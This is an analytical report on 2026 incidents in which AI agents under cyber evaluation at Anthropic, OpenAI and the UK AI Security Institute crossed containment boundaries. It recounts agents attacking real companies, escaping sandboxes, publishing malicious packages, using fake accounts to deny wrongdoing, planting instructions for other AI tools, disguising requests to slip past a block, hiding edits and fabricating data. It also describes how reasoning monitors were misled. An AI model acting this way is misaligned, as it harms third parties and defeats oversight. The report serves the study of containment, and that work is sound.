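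Anthropic's default is no internet access, confirmed before every evaluation, to prevent a repeat of its main fault in July, when a connection was left open by mistake. Anthropic also asks testers to run trial escapes. It recommends having the model first examine the sandbox's settings for weaknesses, and ideally placing the sandbox inside a second one that would contain the model if it escaped the first. The only permitted connection is to the model's own interface, and the access keys for it stay outside the sandbox. This connection could become an indirect path out, so it needs the same scrutiny as a package server.

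Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and set its computing clusters to block all unapproved outbound traffic. It also added a monitor that can block an agent's command before it runs. When the company reviewed recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to the compromise of a system outside the sandbox. Checking the set-up before each run addresses such errors directly, whereas stronger virtual machines would not.

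### The arithmetic of layers

Both companies previously relied on too few barriers and now use several. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose a sandbox has three barriers and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same attempt is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now add a shared weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens all three, and suppose that it defeats them once in 1,000 attempts. On the other 999 attempts the barriers fail independently, as before. The total chance of failure is:

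0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

That is about 1,000 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. Adding a fourth barrier that opens with the same password would leave the total at roughly one in 1,000, while halving the chance that the password leaks would cut the total almost in half.

The difference becomes serious over many runs. In 10,000 attempts, three fully independent barriers would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing together at least once, while barriers with the shared weakness would be expected to fail together about ten times. These rates are invented, and real attempts by agents are less independent than the calculation assumes, because a flaw that one agent finds is still there for the next, and agents that can exchange messages can share it.

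RAND's levels address this concern by counting security layers as independent only if the lab believes each would hold after all the others had failed completely. Testers must attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. The SL5 draft's requirement for encryption devices from two suppliers follows the same reasoning, since two copies of one product are likely to share its bugs.

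OpenAI's sandbox shows how layers that look separate can depend on one another. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container into the virtual machine around it and tried to connect to the internet. The outbound network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then went around them through the package server, whose software the network barrier depended on. OpenAI's two new network layers could still fail together if they share a supplier or an administrator's account, or if both let the same service through.

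### The human gatekeeper

Every arrangement described so far includes a person who reads the output, approves a transfer or decides whether to stop a run. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, divides the problem into preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing its keeper to let it out. An air gap addresses only the first. An agent could still reach the network indirectly by persuading an employee to carry a file to a connected computer.

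The failures that labs reported in 2026 were more ordinary than the manipulation by a superintelligence that writers on AI boxing mainly worried about. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Neither company describes a model persuading a person to do anything. OpenAI found that its models had tried to deceive the automated graders, but it saw little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers.

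A lab can make the gatekeeper's decision depend less on judgement under pressure. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. Applying the same rule to transfers protects against one approver who is careless or corrupt. It protects less against persuasion if both approvers rely on the same misleading account from the agent, so at least one should check the logs directly.

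## What counts as a breach

When a barrier fails, or an agent finds a way round it, a review body has to decide whether the event was a breach. A breach meets four conditions:

1. A boundary existed before the event.
2. Something crossed it, such as a command, a message or a file.
3. Nobody entitled to authorise the crossing had done so.
4. Investigators can attribute the crossing to the AI system or to a person acting for it.

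An incident can count as a breach without harm or intent. Both affect how serious a breach is and who deserves blame, but a review body can establish that a breach occurred before it knows about either. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of 18 incidents, also record authorisation, scope and harm separately. They reject outcome as the test of an agent's conduct because nobody knows the outcome while someone could still prevent it. The outcome can also depend on luck or on an outsider who happens to be careful.

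### Applying the four conditions

A boundary may be a physical barrier, a network setting, a contract or an instruction. If it is written, its wording can matter a lot. The prompts in Anthropic's tests told the models that they had no internet access, which described the environment but did not forbid anything. An agent that reads this and then finds a working connection may conclude that the connection is fake. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction applies even if the agent finds a connection.

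An agent can cross a containment boundary even if its attack fails. If it sends a malicious email to a stranger who deletes it, the attack has failed, but the message has still left the sandbox and reached a real person. An agent can also cross one boundary and fail at the next. During OpenAI's July incident, an agent broke out of its container, but a network barrier then blocked it.

Authorisation depends on who has the power to give it. A tester can let an agent use the tester's own network and attack the tester's own machines, but only another company can let the agent into that company's database. An agent's belief that it has permission does not give it permission. Lemieux and Abouzeid add a category for authorisation that the person in charge left unspecified. This is helpful when an action affects only the tester. When the action reaches somebody else's system, the tester's silence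 makes no difference because the tester could not have authorised the action.

Attribution means establishing who acted, which is often easier than establishing why. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the two separately. For both the Anthropic and the AISI incidents, they have high confidence that the models acted and only medium confidence in the explanations. They rate attribution low in a case where a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, closed an agent's proposed code change and the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer. The agent's operator was anonymous at first, which made it hard to tell how much of the attack was the agent's own doing.

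The fourth condition includes people acting for the system, such as an employee whom an agent persuades to carry a file to a connected computer. It does not cover a technician who leaves a connection open by mistake. The technician makes a breach possible and may deserve most of the blame, but has not crossed the containment boundary.

### Events that resemble a breach

One kind of breach is a sandbox escape, which Anthropic defines as a model exploiting a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems that the sandbox should wall off. An agent can also get out through a misconfiguration, where the barrier works as configured but the configuration is wrong. Both events meet all four conditions, but they need different repairs and are different evidence about the agent, since finding an unknown flaw takes skill and using an open connection takes very little. A connection left open by mistake is a fault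 to fix, but it is not a breach unless an agent uses it.

An out-of-scope action is one outside the assigned task, and it may or may not cross a boundary. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a case that includes both kinds. In May 2026, a user asked an internal OpenAI model for earnings figures for a county. The model searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other people's leaked access keys and used one to log in to a service. When that produced no data, it made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. Using the key was a breach because its owner had not agreed to it. Inventing the values deceived the user but did not give the model any new access, so it was misconduct but not a breach.

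In a failed attempt, the barrier holds. The same study covers three cases in which agents doing ordinary data retrieval probed public data services for weaknesses after normal requests failed. None of the attacks succeeded. A lab still has good reason to investigate such attempts, because they show what the agent will try and the next barrier may be weaker. But counting them as breaches would make a lab with strong barriers and good logs look worse than one whose agents got through unnoticed.

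Stealing a model's weights is a security breach, but not a containment breach if the thief acts on their own behalf and the model does nothing. It is a containment breach if the model copies its own weights out or persuades somebody to do it. Anthropic also lists the theft of weights separately from the danger of its own models hacking their way out of its systems. Anthropic reported in its July account that none of its models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

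Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats it separately from misuse by a malicious user. The essay is about what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and constraints that its developer enforces imperfectly. These circumstances can also produce a breach, but a breach may end as soon as somebody stops the run. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the first alert. At Anthropic, nobody tried to stop the runs because nobody was watching them. This monitoring failure could have hidden a loss of control, but it was not itself a loss of control.

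### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and halted its cyber tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations. It notified the organisations and Irregular, which had built the tests, on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

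Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and none of them limited where the model could look for the flag. Once on the internet, the models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Each of the three incidents involved a different model, and the models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real.

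In one test, Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. Four runs of this test did the same. In all four, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this did not lead it to stop. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The runs obtained passwords and a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), one run also deleted a user's account and downloaded users' chat histories. That run ended its attack only when the company's server stopped responding.

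Anthropic later replayed parts of this run with small changes. Adding a record that showed the company was a real business, years old, made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in about 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent without the record. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of that remaining activity was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already treated the company as real but had not checked whether anyone had authorised the attack.

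Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Registering an account required an email address, and the model spent hundreds of actions trying to get one, at one stage looking for money to pay for a phone number. Early in the run it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's system leaked its passwords to the model, which used them to get into the company's live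 database. The run timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another package.

**An internal research model** lost its target partway through its run because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system. It had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When it later recognised the company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism, because the model was the newest of the three. The September replays weakened that reading. They restarted from the moment of recognition and ran for up to ten more actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of them. It might have stopped eventually in others, but it may have stopped in the original run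 by luck.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. While gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, it discovered a batch that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity, and found no further case as severe.

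All four incidents meet the conditions for a breach. Anthropic had meant the environments to be sealed, the models reached real companies from inside them without those companies' consent, and the records show which model did what. The task could authorise attacks only on targets that Irregular had built, even though the prompts told the models to attack and Anthropic argued in July that attacking an external system was in line with the task.

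None of the incidents was a sandbox escape, though what Anthropic called "an open path" in July took several forms. Opus 4.7's machine was connected directly to the internet. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model got online through the machines it was told to attack. Breaking into those machines was part of the test, but they should not have been able to reach the internet.

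Anthropic's total also leaves out some events that would meet the four conditions. It includes only runs in which a model reached the internet and then gained access to somebody's systems. A model that used the open connection just to read a web page would have crossed the same boundary but would not be counted.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself acts in ways its developer did not intend, whereas an operational failure lies in how people set up and ran the test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had used an open connection, that the prompts had misled them, and that the newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. On 31 August, Anthropic took a stricter view, attributing the incidents to an operational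 security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment went further and called the models' actions misaligned.

Some critics blamed the people involved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American in August. She warned that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. After the September assessment, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still described a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because one partner had built all four tests.

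Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, told Scientific American that agents had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Because this had happened with models from several developers, he thought it was probably a persistent problem and not a quirk of one company's training. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the summer's incidents as one phenomenon, because OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's had been connected by accident, and AISI's on purpose. He saw the lack of monitoring as their common feature.

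Anthropic's experiments give some support to each side. When its researchers replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model took it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. That option would probably have prevented the original breach, and perhaps the one by Opus 4.6. But the set-up cannot explain differences between models in the same test. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5. The absolute figures are unreliable because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, it put the same pressure on every model, so a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the testers.

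To some extent, this was both an operational and an alignment failure. Somebody's mistake gave the models a connection, and the models then used it in ways that a better-trained model would have been less likely to. How much each failure contributed affects what Anthropic should fix, but not whether a breach took place. The company had established that there was a breach within two days of starting to look.

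### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's case is harder to classify because AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. From 25 to 28 July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made a total of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test looked at the agent's activity and found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that later that day the institute cut off all users' access to the models and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre.

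AISI's investigators reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent over about 34 hours, as shown by Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced parts of AISI's technical report on his blog. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It submitted a change containing hidden malicious code, emailed the project's two maintainers under invented identities, and planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding tools into running the code.

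A member of the public then warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and used a second account to post what looked like an independent review supporting its denial. Its reasoning shows it planned to delay this post so the two would not seem coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Another person, suspicious of the code, ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. Agents in other runs found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them on GitHub.

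AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that a few actions had limited effects and that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided. The discovery of a malicious submission to strangers had been enough for AISI to declare the incident, before it assessed the harm.

The agents did not breach the boundary that AISI enforced. None of them broke out of the virtual machines or attacked AISI's other systems, and the technical report, as Willison quotes it, describes the internet access as deliberate and "not due to sandbox escape". There was also hardly a stated rule to break, because AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI explained that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, so it was relying on the models to observe limits it had not written down.

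GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, which existed before the test and which AISI had no power to waive. Relying on those terms keeps investigators from inventing a rule afterwards to fit what went wrong. But if every violation of a website's terms were a containment breach, an agent that merely opened a second account would have committed one, and most people would not call that a breach. The worst of the 19 actions was a breach on firmer grounds, because the agent sent malicious code to real people who had no part in the test and briefly gained access to a computing environment that one of them controlled. Trying to get the code into the project counts only as a failed attempt, and some of the remaining actions may have been no more than out of scope.

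Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers had attacked real targets. The set-up made the attacks possible, and in some runs a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within its intended limits. But other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, and behavior differed between models. Assuming each run used a single model, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs, although some may have lacked the skill to get that far.

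*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later AISI study of how much an explicit rule would have helped. The researchers reconstructed the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, which long-running agents use in place of a full record, and let it continue with simulated tools. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 samples out of 25. An explicit rule therefore helped far more than evidence that the situation was real, but a lab could not rely on it alone. Anthropic analysed the incident separately, and both groups found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's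 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), however, they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often realise they are being tested.

### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Both organisations published the number of runs they examined, so it is easy to calculate a rate for each:

- Anthropic, July count: 6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.0043 per cent, or about 1 run in 23,500.
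- AISI: 10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2 per cent, or about 1 run in 12.

AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but that does not mean AISI's tests were 1,900 times as dangerous or its agents that much worse behaved.

Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems, and found six. AISI counted any run in which an agent took an action outside the limits of the test, whether or not it succeeded, and found ten. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might fall to one, for the agent that got into a stranger's isolated environment, or to zero if that environment did not qualify as an organisation's system. A count of one in 122 runs would give AISI a rate of about 0.8 per cent, a tenth of the rate it published.

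The denominators differ even more. AISI's 122 runs all had open internet access, took place over four days and used one of two closely related challenges, and Mythos 5 made more than a third of them. Anthropic's 141,006 runs came from many tests and models, and were runs in which a model could have obtained access. In most of them, the model presumably never encountered a missing target or a real company that shared its target's name. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept only AISI's figures as a measure of exposure, meaning the number of runs that could have gone wrong in the same way. Anthropic's figure is better understood as the size of a search. When the company extended the search to 481 million records, it had seven affected runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell between July and September because Anthropic searched many more records, most of them unrelated to hacking, not because the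 models had become safer.

The affected runs are also not independent of one another. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs involved the same test and the same company, so one unlucky choice of name produced two-thirds of the total. At AISI, some agents picked up what others had left behind. To get comparable rates, a lab would have to run the same models on the same tasks with the same access, keep the runs separate, and count the same kind of event.

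### Event types and the four conditions

The table applies the four conditions to each type of event. The last column shows only whether the event counts as a containment breach, so an event marked "No" may still be serious.

| Event | Did a boundary exist? | Did something cross it? | Was the crossing unauthorised? | Did the system, or a person acting for it, do it? | Containment breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
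| Sandbox escape | Yes, with a flaw in the barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of a misconfiguration | Yes, but the settings did not enforce it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misconfiguration that no agent uses | Yes, but the settings did not enforce it | No | No crossing to authorise | No | No |
| Out-of-scope action within systems the agent may use | Only the limits of the task | No | No crossing to authorise | Yes | No |
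| Out-of-scope action that enters an outsider's system over a permitted connection | Yes, the outsider's | Yes | Yes, unless the outsider agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Failed attempt | Yes | No | It would have been | Yes | No |
| Theft of weights by an outsider | Yes, around the stored weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model copies its own weights out | Yes, around the stored weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
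| Loss of control | Usually | Not necessarily | Depends on the event | Yes | Only if the system also crosses a boundary |

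## What makes a breach deliberate

A breach is deliberate if the agent or person responsible knew of the boundary and crossed it anyway. Once a review body has established that a breach took place, it still has to ask what they knew, because the answer affects what it should do next. A lab can explain the boundary to someone who crossed it unknowingly, but repeating the explanation is unlikely to help if they already understood it. Criminal law has well-developed categories for what people know when they break a rule.

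### Four grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures, defines four grades of fault. Suppose a lab forbids staff to move disks from an isolated test machine to any computer with an internet connection. An employee does so, and a program that an agent had hidden on the disk gets online. The grade depends on the employee's state of mind:

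- Purpose: the person consciously aims at the result. The employee wants the program to get out and moves the disk for that reason.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain of the result without aiming at it. The employee only wants to finish a report on a faster computer, but has seen the program and knows that it will connect as soon as it can.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A colleague has warned that the agent may have written something to the disk, and the employee uses it without scanning it.
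- Negligence: the person fails to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. It never occurs to the employee that the disk might hold anything except the report, although the lab's training covered this danger.

For recklessness and negligence, the code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small lapse is not enough.

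The code applies these grades to each part of an offence separately. If all four employees knew that the rule forbade moving the disk, they all broke it deliberately, although only the first wanted the program to get out. Similarly, an AI agent might know that a company is real without knowing that it is off limits, or know that it is off limits but think it is simulated.

### When the lab asks for an escape

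A model that gets out of a sandbox on purpose has not breached containment if the people in charge asked it to. Labs have good reason to ask, since a capable model may find weaknesses that its testers missed. Anthropic wants outside testers who run trial escapes to tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. Under that instruction, the model may attack the sandbox and report its escape, but it may not do anything else once it is outside. The same attack would be a breach if the model made it during an ordinary test because its assigned task was too difficult.

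A model that does what it was asked and then goes further is harder to judge. In April 2026, Anthropic described such a case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of how it tested the model. An earlier version of the model was working in a secured sandbox that was meant to reach only a few predetermined services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to send a message to the researcher running the test. The model developed a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and notified the researcher in an unexpected email. Without being asked, it also posted details of the exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic interpreted this as an effort to demonstrate success.

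The instruction covered the escape and the message, so the escape was not a breach. It probably covered the internet access too, since the user had left the method open and the model needed some way to reach the researcher. The posts were a breach because the instruction allowed the model to cross the boundary only for a stated purpose, which it could achieve without publishing anything. Similarly, a company that asks someone to test its defences has not agreed to let them publish the weaknesses.

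It is less clear whether the posts were a deliberate breach. The model evidently meant to publish the details, but Anthropic's description of the test does not establish whether the model understood that it was exceeding its instructions. Anthropic calls this group of incidents "reckless", but says it uses the word loosely for a model that appears to ignore stated or common-sense safety limits, and does not generally mean to imply anything about how the model itself assessed the risk. Legal recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so the label describes the conduct without establishing the degree of fault. Anthropic also says that the model did not fully escape containment, because it did not show that it could access its own weights or any internal system.

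Other incidents in the system card are better evidence that the model knew an action was forbidden. In one, a software control blocked an earlier version of the model from starting a process with extra privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising the request. In another, the model found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic found such cover-ups in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. People rarely hide actions they believe are permitted, so hiding an action from a supervisor is evidence of knowledge even without an admission.

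### What OpenAI's agents knew

Much of the evidence about what agents knew comes from the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it independently by analysing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

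Each agent's instructions told it to attack its target through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken this way, which means many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90 per cent joined it.

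Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise.

One agent inferred that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and declined to take part. A second agent had a key that would have let it reboot or delete running Hugging Face machines. It chose not to on ethical grounds but kept using its stolen credentials. A third wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access and first asked the message board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent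 complied.

These cases show that at least some agents could act on their doubts. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. They searched all the transcripts and found between three and six examples of an agent even considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did. One had noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task.

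There is less evidence about whether the agents knew they were doing something unintended than about whether they took part. The researchers ran automated classifiers for this knowledge over only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the proportion of the 700 agents that knew is unknown. They also did much of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents look better than they were. This kind of error is more likely to make the analysis miss agents that knew than wrongly count agents that didn't.

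### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic's models rarely said so plainly that they were exceeding their limits. In August, Anthropic identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task, which it called recklessness. It used "motivated reasoning" to mean that the models, which had first been told their environment was simulated, may then have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that preserved this belief. It left open whether they had knowingly disregarded those signs.

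In September, Anthropic renamed the first problem "biased reasoning" and published experiments on what the models had understood. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it could reach was simulated. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of its commands in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but rarely did so during the task.

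The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, it did so in close to zero per cent, although it had seen many more signs that the internet was real. Anthropic called the model's assessment negligent because it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

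The legal grades help distinguish the three models that Anthropic studied in depth. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Its failure to check looks like recklessness if it realised it might lack permission and like negligence if it didn't. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and misread the results, which is closer to negligence. Mythos 5 is the hardest to place, because its grade depends on whether it really believed what it wrote about the simulation.

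### From written reasoning to knowledge

The argument that an agent knowingly breached containment has five premises:

1. Before acting, the agent wrote that the action was outside what it was allowed to do.
2. The statement reflected information that could influence the agent's behaviour.
3. The agent took the limit to apply in its situation, even if it thought that part of the situation was simulated.
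4. An agent that has this information and can use it to choose its actions knows of the boundary, in the sense that matters for judging a breach.
5. The agent took the action anyway.

If all five premises are true, the agent crossed the boundary knowingly. Investigators can usually check the first and last against the transcripts, unless the agent has tampered with them. At OpenAI, roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, though Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents did not seem to be trying to manipulate their written reasoning. The other three premises are more contentious.

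#### Does the writing reflect what drives the model?

A model's written reasoning does not include everything that influences its actions. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions, it regularly found patterns associated with rule violation and concealment, even where the written reasoning contained no clear sign of them. Anthropic tries to avoid training on written reasoning because a model could learn to hide how it actually reasons. By spring 2026, however, it had discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally done so.

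These findings mainly weaken conclusions drawn from an agent's silence, since it may have known about a boundary it never mentioned. An admission is harder to dismiss, because writing that an action is out of scope does nothing to justify taking it. But an agent looking for an excuse might well write that everything around it is simulated. A review body should therefore usually give more weight to admissions than to excuses.

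Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had recognised a real company. The model backed off in every replay when researchers inserted a statement that the situation was real, in none when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated, and in 14 per cent when the insertion was neutral. The model's written reasoning therefore affected its behaviour, at least at that point in the run.

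The corresponding test of Mythos 5 gave a different result. Adding signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the malicious package raised from about 11 to 88 per cent the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. Whether the model wrote that its target might be real is therefore a poor guide to what it would do.

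#### Could the model have believed it was in a simulation?

An agent that believes a target is simulated may still know that the target is off limits, because rules about scope apply inside an exercise too. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use one particular flaw, so attacking Hugging Face would have broken those instructions even if the target had been a replica. The belief matters more in Anthropic's cases. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag, so whether an attack was permissible depended largely on whether the target was real.

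The Model Penal Code also covers people who suspect the truth and avoid finding out. It treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. Under this test, the deciding question for Mythos 5 is whether it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Some of Anthropic's results suggest that Mythos 5's belief that its environment was simulated was not entirely sincere. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only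 7 per cent. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce made-up explanations.

Other results suggest that the belief had some effect. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A model that sincerely believed in the simulation might behave this way, but so might one that had used the simulation as an excuse and no longer could. Recklessness seems to be the highest grade the evidence supports with any confidence.

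AISI researchers were also not yet sure when the Mythos 5 agent that submitted malicious code to a real project "understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent explicitly considered in its reasoning whether the environment was real. After a GitHub user identified the code as malicious, the agent replaced it with a new malicious version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

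#### Can software have intent?

The code defines purpose as a conscious aim and recklessness as conscious disregard, and nobody has shown that a language model is conscious of anything. When an agent writes that it is breaking a rule, it may only be reproducing how people write in such situations. The grades also exist largely to decide how much blame and punishment a person deserves, and it is unclear what punishing a model would achieve.

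Knowledge in a narrower sense does not require consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and aims if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. On a similar view, an agent knows of a boundary if it has information about the boundary and can use that information to decide what to do. Researchers can test this by changing the information and observing whether the agent acts differently. The result helps a lab predict whether clearer instructions would prevent another breach.

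Knowledge in this sense is not enough to make an agent blameworthy, and it does not excuse the people who ran the agent. A tester who negligently failed to check the sandbox is no less negligent because the agent knew what it was doing.

### Judging by behaviour alone

A review body could set aside what the agent knew and judge only what it did. It would ask whether the agent had been given a clear limit, whether it crossed that limit, whether it hid this from its operators, and whether it stopped when warned. Anthropic already uses "reckless" loosely, in much the same way.

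This approach is less vulnerable to a persuasive excuse. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' written reasoning after a run. They missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents.

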